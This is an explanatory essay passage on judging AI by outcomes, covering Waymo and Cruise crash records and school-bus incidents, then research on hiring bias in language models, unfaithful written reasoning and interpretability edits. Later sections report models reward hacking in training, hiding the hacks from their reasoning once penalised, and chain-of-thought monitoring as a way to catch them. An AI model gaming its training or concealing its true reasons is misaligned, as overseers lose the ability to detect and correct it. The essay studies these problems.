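Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before their absence means much. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5%:

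n = −ln(0.05) / r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Robotaxis would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

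More frequent events need far less driving. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

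Waymo's cars do have injury crashes, so the company needed more miles than this. Its researchers compared overall crash rates at 7.1 million miles. They first reached statistical conclusions about airbag and serious-injury crashes at 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

Injury rates are a good guide to death rates only if the two decrease together. A car that avoided nearly all minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian when travelling at 40 mph could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

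### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
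| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Chance cannot explain reductions this large, so if the figures are misleading, the problem must be in the comparison with human drivers.

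The counts include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something while driving, whoever was at fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions (88 instead of 169), probably because a Waymo car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over whether the one behind hits it.

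### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's crash counts come from reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until 2025 this included even the slightest contact. Human drivers report much less. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because the two sets of records are more alike for these.

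The company estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Comparing a single fleet's rate with one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

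Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The adjustments have the greatest effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found a rate of 1.27 in police reports from the wider urban area. In Phoenix the two figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the allowance for unreported crashes accounts for the whole difference. In San Francisco it accounts for only a small part, and most of the rest probably comes from the extra weight on the dense city centre. That weighting is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model. As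 a rough check, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 that the same paper found across four cities.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo wrote the analysis, which is the most obvious objection to it, but the methods have passed peer review, the crash data are public, and Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked the result independently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of the 736 (22%), including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

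Over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, those 64 crashes amount to a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60–75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but this method has different weaknesses from Waymo's and also finds that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers.

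The independent check still relied on driverless mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures for each location.

Another objection, made by analysts quoted by Quartz (2026), is that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. This does not make the comparison unfair, because the human figures come from the same cities, but it limits the conclusion. The cities have little snow, and the main results exclude freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes. The published crash rates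 could not have shown how well the cars handle such roads.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars by also comparing Waymo with recent models. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% lower than those for recent models. Nobody has comparable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Beating the average is good evidence that replacing ordinary driving with Waymo's reduces harm, but as Teoh and colleagues say, it does not by itself make the cars "safe".

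About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

A more serious weakness is that the totals combine many versions of the software. A new version with a dangerous fault would add only a few weeks of driving to a record of 271 million miles.

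### Whether anyone can judge fatal crashes yet

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault, as does the human benchmark.

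The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a human fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A single fatal crash for Waymo would be good evidence that its rate is lower, but three could easily be luck. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death but does not publish the deaths separately. It accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

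As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many typical human errors, but simulations of past human crashes cannot reveal errors that only a computer would make.

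### Driving past stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that there had probably been earlier incidents because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

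NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

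The fault caused no collisions, so the crash figures would have looked normal even though most of the fleet ran the faulty software for about two months, or very roughly 17 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. The evidence of the fault came from Waymo's own monitoring, 12 traffic citations and the cameras on school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of 19 incidents recorded by Austin's school district, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

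On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop driving in Austin while children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. It believed its updated cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

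The incidents continued, and in at least one the cause was different: a human check meant to make the system safer overrode a car that had already stopped correctly. The incident is described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

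Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people. That doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road at those hours. The law requires every driver to stop, and a company can correct its whole fleet, which nobody can do with a city's drivers. But because the cars run the same software, one bad release can make thousands of them break the rule at once.

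In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the recorded incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, although a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation.

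Even when a car hits someone, a crash count doesn't show whether the car was driving cautiously enough. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. This counts as one pedestrian injury. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which depends on its speed, what its sensors could detect and when it braked.

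### The Cruise collision and the missing part of the report

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such an impact.

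Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said the company had not disclosed it at their first meeting either, and suspended its permit for driverless cars later that month. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out what happened after the impact. In 2024 Cruise admitted it had submitted a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

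Officials needed the full video and an honest account of it, but they did not need to understand the network to see that a car must not move with a person underneath it. The omission also undermines the case for judging by outcomes, because the same reporting system supplies the data for crash statistics. The count would still have included the collision, but not the part that mattered most. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash descriptions they read, and some companies had redacted the whole text.

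### Crash investigation as a form of explanation

A crash investigation explains one event by reconstructing what the car detected, what the software calculated, what the car did and how people contributed. Unlike a saliency map or a feature attribution, it uses records made at the time, which investigators can check against video from other sources.

| Event | Evidence that explained it | What remains unexplained about the network |
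|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The history of software releases and the calculation that the car was blocking the bus | Why the new prediction method made that mistake |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Bus cameras and the message to the remote assistant | Why the car needed to ask |
| Cruise collision | Video and the recorded classification of the impact | Why the software misclassified it |

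In each case, investigators could identify a remedy without answering the question in the last column. Waymo changed which instruction took priority, and Cruise changed how its cars responded after a collision. Retraining remote assistants would require no knowledge of the network.

Understanding the networks could still be valuable, especially if NHTSA finds that the school-bus fix failed for reasons that do not appear in the logs. An engineer who knew why the prediction method misjudged buses might also find the same weakness around ambulances or road crews before anyone was in danger. But there is no public evidence that anyone found any of these faults through such explanations. Much of the diagnosis came from the recorded outputs of each stage, which is a good reason to require companies to design systems that produce such records and to keep them.

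### Why parole, hiring and credit have no crash rate

Crashes are hard to miss, since they usually do visible damage at once and the car's sensors record them. By contrast, parole boards, lenders and employers see only the mistakes they make when they approve someone. When a parole board keeps someone in prison who would never have reoffended, a lender refuses a reliable borrower, or an employer rejects the best candidate, there is no event to count.

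Suppose a lender approves 8,000 applicants and refuses 2,000. If 400 of the approved borrowers default, the lender knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes. If 1,400 of the people it refused would have repaid, it made another 1,400 mistakes that it never sees. A new model that refused more people could reduce defaults to 300 and look safer while making more mistakes overall.

A lender could estimate what share of the applicants it normally refuses would repay by lending to a random sample of them. If 140 out of 200 repaid, the estimate would be about 70%, give or take six percentage points, but the lender would lose money on the other 60 loans. A parole board could hardly justify a similar experiment, because it would have to release a random sample of prisoners it considered dangerous.

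Robotaxis can also be compared with human drivers, because police and highway agencies have recorded crashes and traffic for decades. Most institutions, unlike Amsterdam, don't know how often their own staff make mistakes. People also largely agree on what counts as an injury, whereas arrest records partly reflect where police look for crime, and employee ratings reflect managers' opinions.

Some driving errors are just as easy to miss. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody, but Austin could document these incidents because its buses carried cameras. Lenders and welfare offices could create a similar record by having experts re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

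## Language models that screen job applicants and give reasons

Employers have no measure like a crash rate for judging their hiring decisions. Many now screen applicants with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can write reasons for each decision in plain English. If those reasons accurately reflected how the model reached its decision, they could help recruiters catch bad rejections and help applicants contest them.

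Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared the reasons models gave for their screening decisions with a known cause. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, so any consistent difference in the decisions had to come from race or gender.

### Bias that appeared with realistic details

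The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. Each model's output was a decision on whether to interview the candidate. The researchers measured bias as the gap in interview rates between, for example, the Black and white versions of the same résumés.

Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and these did too when the prompt contained few other details. With those prompts, four models with public weights had racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points.

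Karvonen and Marks next added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged across the four instructions, and up to 15 with a single instruction.

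All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the generally smaller gender gaps favoured women over men. One of the four instructions had explicitly ruled out discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the bias, but the bias remained when they deleted that language. The bias also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

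The effect was hard to predict. When the three leading models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested only one version of its prompt might therefore find no bias and then introduce it by changing a line.

Part of the explanation may be that the models became more selective. In the simple setting, the four models with public weights accepted 86–95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With the added details, Mistral accepted only 40%. If a model scores candidates on a bell curve and accepts everyone above a cutoff, a preference strong enough to cause an 11-point gap at 40% acceptance would cause a gap of about 6 points at Mistral's original rate of 87%. The measured gap at that rate was only 2 points, so selectivity probably accounts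 for some of the change, and the added text seems to have strengthened the preference as well.

Removing names would not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and instead listed each candidate's membership in a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but an edit that weakened the models' internal signal for race also reduced this gap.

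The experiment still simplifies real hiring. It covered one occupation, two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description.

### The same résumé with two sets of reasons

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for words about race or gender and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender in the settings where the models' decisions were biased.

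They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates at rates 10–11 points higher than for white and male ones. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no acknowledgment of race or gender. The table shows how it treated one of these résumés.

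| Fact in the résumé | "Tamika Williams", accepted | "Todd Baker", rejected |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years of experience | Makes the candidate worth interviewing | Solid, but perhaps not in the top tier |
| Career mostly in the military and government | The core skills will transfer | The candidate lacks experience at a modern technology company |
| Unpolished presentation | A flaw that the strengths outweigh | One of the reasons for rejection |

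A borderline résumé might get different answers on two runs even with the same name, so one pair proves little. The evidence that identity mattered is the gap across all the résumés. But the pair shows why a recruiter would struggle to catch the problem. Each comment is a reasonable one about the résumé, so someone who read only the rejection would see nothing wrong with it.

Such reasons could also mislead the applicant. For a fully automated decision, the EU's highest court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". If a company sent Baker the model's reasoning, the account would be clear and specific but might omit the factor that kept him from getting an interview. He might then spend a year gaining experience in the technology industry, even though his lack of it had not been decisive.

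### Audits of later models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for influences on a model's decisions that are missing from its stated reasons. The program uses a language model to generate a list of factors that might matter, based on a few applications. It then produces two versions of each application, with and without a factor, and counts how often the screening model's decision changes in each direction. The program reports an unmentioned bias if the difference between the two counts is statistically significant and the factor appears in the screening model's stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

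The researchers ran this on seven models from 2025, using the résumés from the earlier study. Every model showed at least one unmentioned race or gender effect of about 3–5 points, and most favoured Black or female candidates. The search also found effects that nobody had specified in advance, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in one model. However, the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the effects across all the tasks they studied.

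Arcuschin and colleagues' results are more mixed than those of Karvonen and Marks, who found complete silence. In many other cases, the program set a factor aside because the models did cite it. But they count even a statement that gender is *not* a factor as citing it. Such a statement would reassure a recruiter, perhaps wrongly.

They found the same problem with loans. Adding a sentence about the applicant's membership of a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

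A larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates for real job adverts. The newest models were released in April 2026. The table shows four of the results.

| Model | Racial gap in acceptance | Gender gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favour of white candidates | 1.9 points in favour of men |
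| Claude 3 Haiku | None that was statistically significant | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black candidates | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | None that was statistically significant | None that was statistically significant |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male candidates. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, human recruiters favoured white candidates by 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias the models had learned from human text and then began to remove it.

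The result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging, but it does not show that the problem is gone. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, turned off reasoning in the models that had it, and included no text about company culture. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair in a setting like that. Neither later audit repeats Karvonen and Marks's realistic setting on a 2026 model, although the two published their code and data.

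The direction of bias may also depend on the wording of the job advert. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced that gendered framing when it assessed candidates.

### Why written reasoning can leave out a cause

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and runs its whole network once for each. When it writes the final "yes" or "no", its input includes both the reasoning it has just written, which researchers call a chain of thought, and the résumé, including the name. The name can affect the answer directly. It can also affect which facts the reasoning stresses, as in the table about Williams and Baker, without the reasoning ever mentioning race.

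Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reasons a language model gives can leave out what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes how they added a hint to a question, suggesting a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention it.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test of these. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones,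 but the comparison covered only three models and one type of hint.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to reward hacking, which is when a model earns a good grade in training without doing the task properly. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

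Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

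The same thing could happen in hiring. A developer who penalises a model for discussing an applicant's race may teach it to leave race out of its reasons while race still affects its decisions. Nobody has shown that this explains Karvonen and Marks's results, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat reasoning that never mentions race as proof that anti-bias training has worked.

### Reasoning as evidence of misconduct

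Other researchers think written reasoning is valuable even if it is incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers describe using GPT-4o to watch for reward hacking by a more capable model during training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. For one kind of cheating, Naru News reports detection rates of 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it.

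OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) gives a reason to expect this to last. It found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contains, and a model without that control cannot easily hide a plan there. However, Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more control than other models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

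Researchers also disagree about what faithfulness requires. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible, since any short account of a complicated process leaves something out. The argument matters less in hiring, where an accurate list of minor considerations is of little use to a rejected applicant if it omits an unlawful reason.

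Karvonen and Marks suggest that the difference comes from the task. A model may be unable to solve a hard programming problem without writing out the steps, so the steps are likely to reveal how it reached its answer. It can judge a résumé without writing anything, and there are always respectable reasons to accept or reject a candidate with a mixed record.

A model's stated reasoning is also much better at revealing misconduct than at ruling it out. If a model relies on an improper factor in 20 of 100 decisions and mentions it in a quarter of those, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used, then five explanations will mention the factor and readers can act on them. Of the 95 that don't, 15 will come from decisions that relied on it. An explanation that doesn't mention the factor therefore lowers the chance that the model relied on it only from 20% to about 16%. Such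 explanations are useful to a developer who monitors thousands of decisions and needs to catch some of the bad ones, but they do little for a single applicant.

### Editing the internal signal for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also looked for a remedy inside the models. Each layer of a network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, meaning a particular combination that rises or falls as the concept becomes more or less present. The researchers found directions for race and gender and neutralised them in four steps:

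1. They gave the model short invented scenarios that signalled different races or genders, and averaged each layer's activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get the direction. They also divided each number by how much it normally varies, so that erratic numbers would not dominate.
3. They measured where each group's average fell along the direction and took the midpoint.
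4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to that midpoint along the direction and left everything else unchanged.

In symbols, if v is the list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited list is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u is the position of v along the direction. As a made-up example with two activations instead of thousands, suppose the averages are (6, 8) for scenarios about white people and (0, 0) for scenarios about Black people, and both activations vary equally. The direction is then (0.6, 0.8), and a position along it is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The two averages have positions 10 and 0, so the midpoint is 5.

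| The same résumé | With a white-sounding name | With a Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before the edit | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Position along the direction | 7 | 2 |
| Shift needed to reach 5 | −2 | +3 |
| Activations after the edit | (3.8, 3.4) | (3.8, 3.4) |

After the edit, the two versions are identical, so later layers process them the same way. In a real model, a name also affects the activations in other ways, so the edit can reduce bias without removing it completely.

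The researchers applied the edit at every layer and to every token. In the realistic settings, it reduced the gaps in the four models with public weights to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios with no company text, but the edit worked on real résumés with different companies and instructions, a test the written instructions had failed.

The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but the edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer. Bringing two equally sized groups with a 12-point gap to a level between their old rates would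 move the average by at most six points, and an equally large gender gap would add at most another six. Together, these would explain at most 12 points of the 13.5-point rise.

This fix resembles correcting the asthma term in the pneumonia model, except that doctors could also read every other term in that model. The researchers changed one harmful signal in a network that remains opaque, and they still do not know why a page about company culture brought out the bias.

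### What research on model internals can support so far

Orgad and colleagues propose judging this kind of research by whether it leads to better decisions than simpler methods do. The hiring edit does well by that standard, since it beat written instructions, worked in new settings and did limited damage to the model's other abilities. Its success over written instructions is an exception to the results of the benchmark they cite, where plain instructions often worked better.

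They list other uses that could help an organisation deploy a model:

- Internal signals can indicate that a model is uncertain or that an input is unlike its training data, so the organisation can send the case to a person or another model.
- Researchers can copy activations from one run into another to test whether a medical model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details.
- Developers can examine activations in a safety audit before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

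None of these fully explains a decision. Orgad and colleagues note that many studies of language models examine only the prediction of a single token, while a real system writes many. They also think precise repairs to a network are not yet fully practical. Most importantly for regulators, they consider the problem of verifying that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism largely unsolved, even when its weights are public. An auditor might find a direction for race and neutralise it, but could not certify that the model has no other route to the same bias.

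Karvonen and Marks were less successful at predicting bias from a model's internals than at removing it. They took models that looked fair in the simple setting and counted how many of the internal features that most affected the decision were related to race or gender. Models with higher counts seemed to become more biased in the realistic setting. But Karvonen and Marks had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which instructions would fail.

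An employer that pays for a commercial model also usually lacks the access to make such an edit itself, so it has to rely on the developer.

### Whether opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity was already keeping AI out of some high-stakes uses because developers could not set firm limits on a model's possible errors. In some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law also requires reasons that an opaque model cannot supply. The US government's AI Action Plan (2025) made a similar point about defence and other work where lives are at stake, arguing that if experts often cannot explain a model's outputs, they will struggle to predict what it will do next.

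Amodei's mortgage example is apt because US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusals. But deep networks are used in breast screening and self-driving taxis despite their opacity, and people can measure the results there. Opaque AI is also used in hiring, where results are much harder to measure. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday, whose software includes AI screening. Unlike borrowers, rejected job applicants have no general right to reasons under US federal law, so employers face less pressure than lenders to explain their decisions.

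Language models have become far more capable since 2025 and can now produce mathematical proofs that software checks line by line. That progress may not carry over to hiring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

Most of hiring is open-ended. Software can check whether an applicant has a nursing licence, and a test can measure mathematical ability, as one did in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters. But nobody can check whether the best of 200 applicants got the interview, because the employer sees the work of only the person it hires. A model could therefore become much better at mathematics without anyone knowing whether it had become better at choosing staff.

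It is easier to check whether a model treats applicants equally than whether it judges them well. An employer can change the names on past applications and run its model again, which doesn't require knowing who would have been best at the job. It should use its real prompts, including the company text and the instruction about how many people to interview, and repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model. The test would not detect every kind of bias, since a model can treat identical applicants alike and still be unfair to a group, as Amsterdam's was.

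Applicants usually cannot run this test themselves. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. As Gao and colleagues describe the case, the claims concern unequal treatment, not a failure to disclose reasons. Giving every rejected applicant a paragraph like the one about Todd Baker would have provided little evidence about these claims. The software's decisions on matched applications would be much better evidence.
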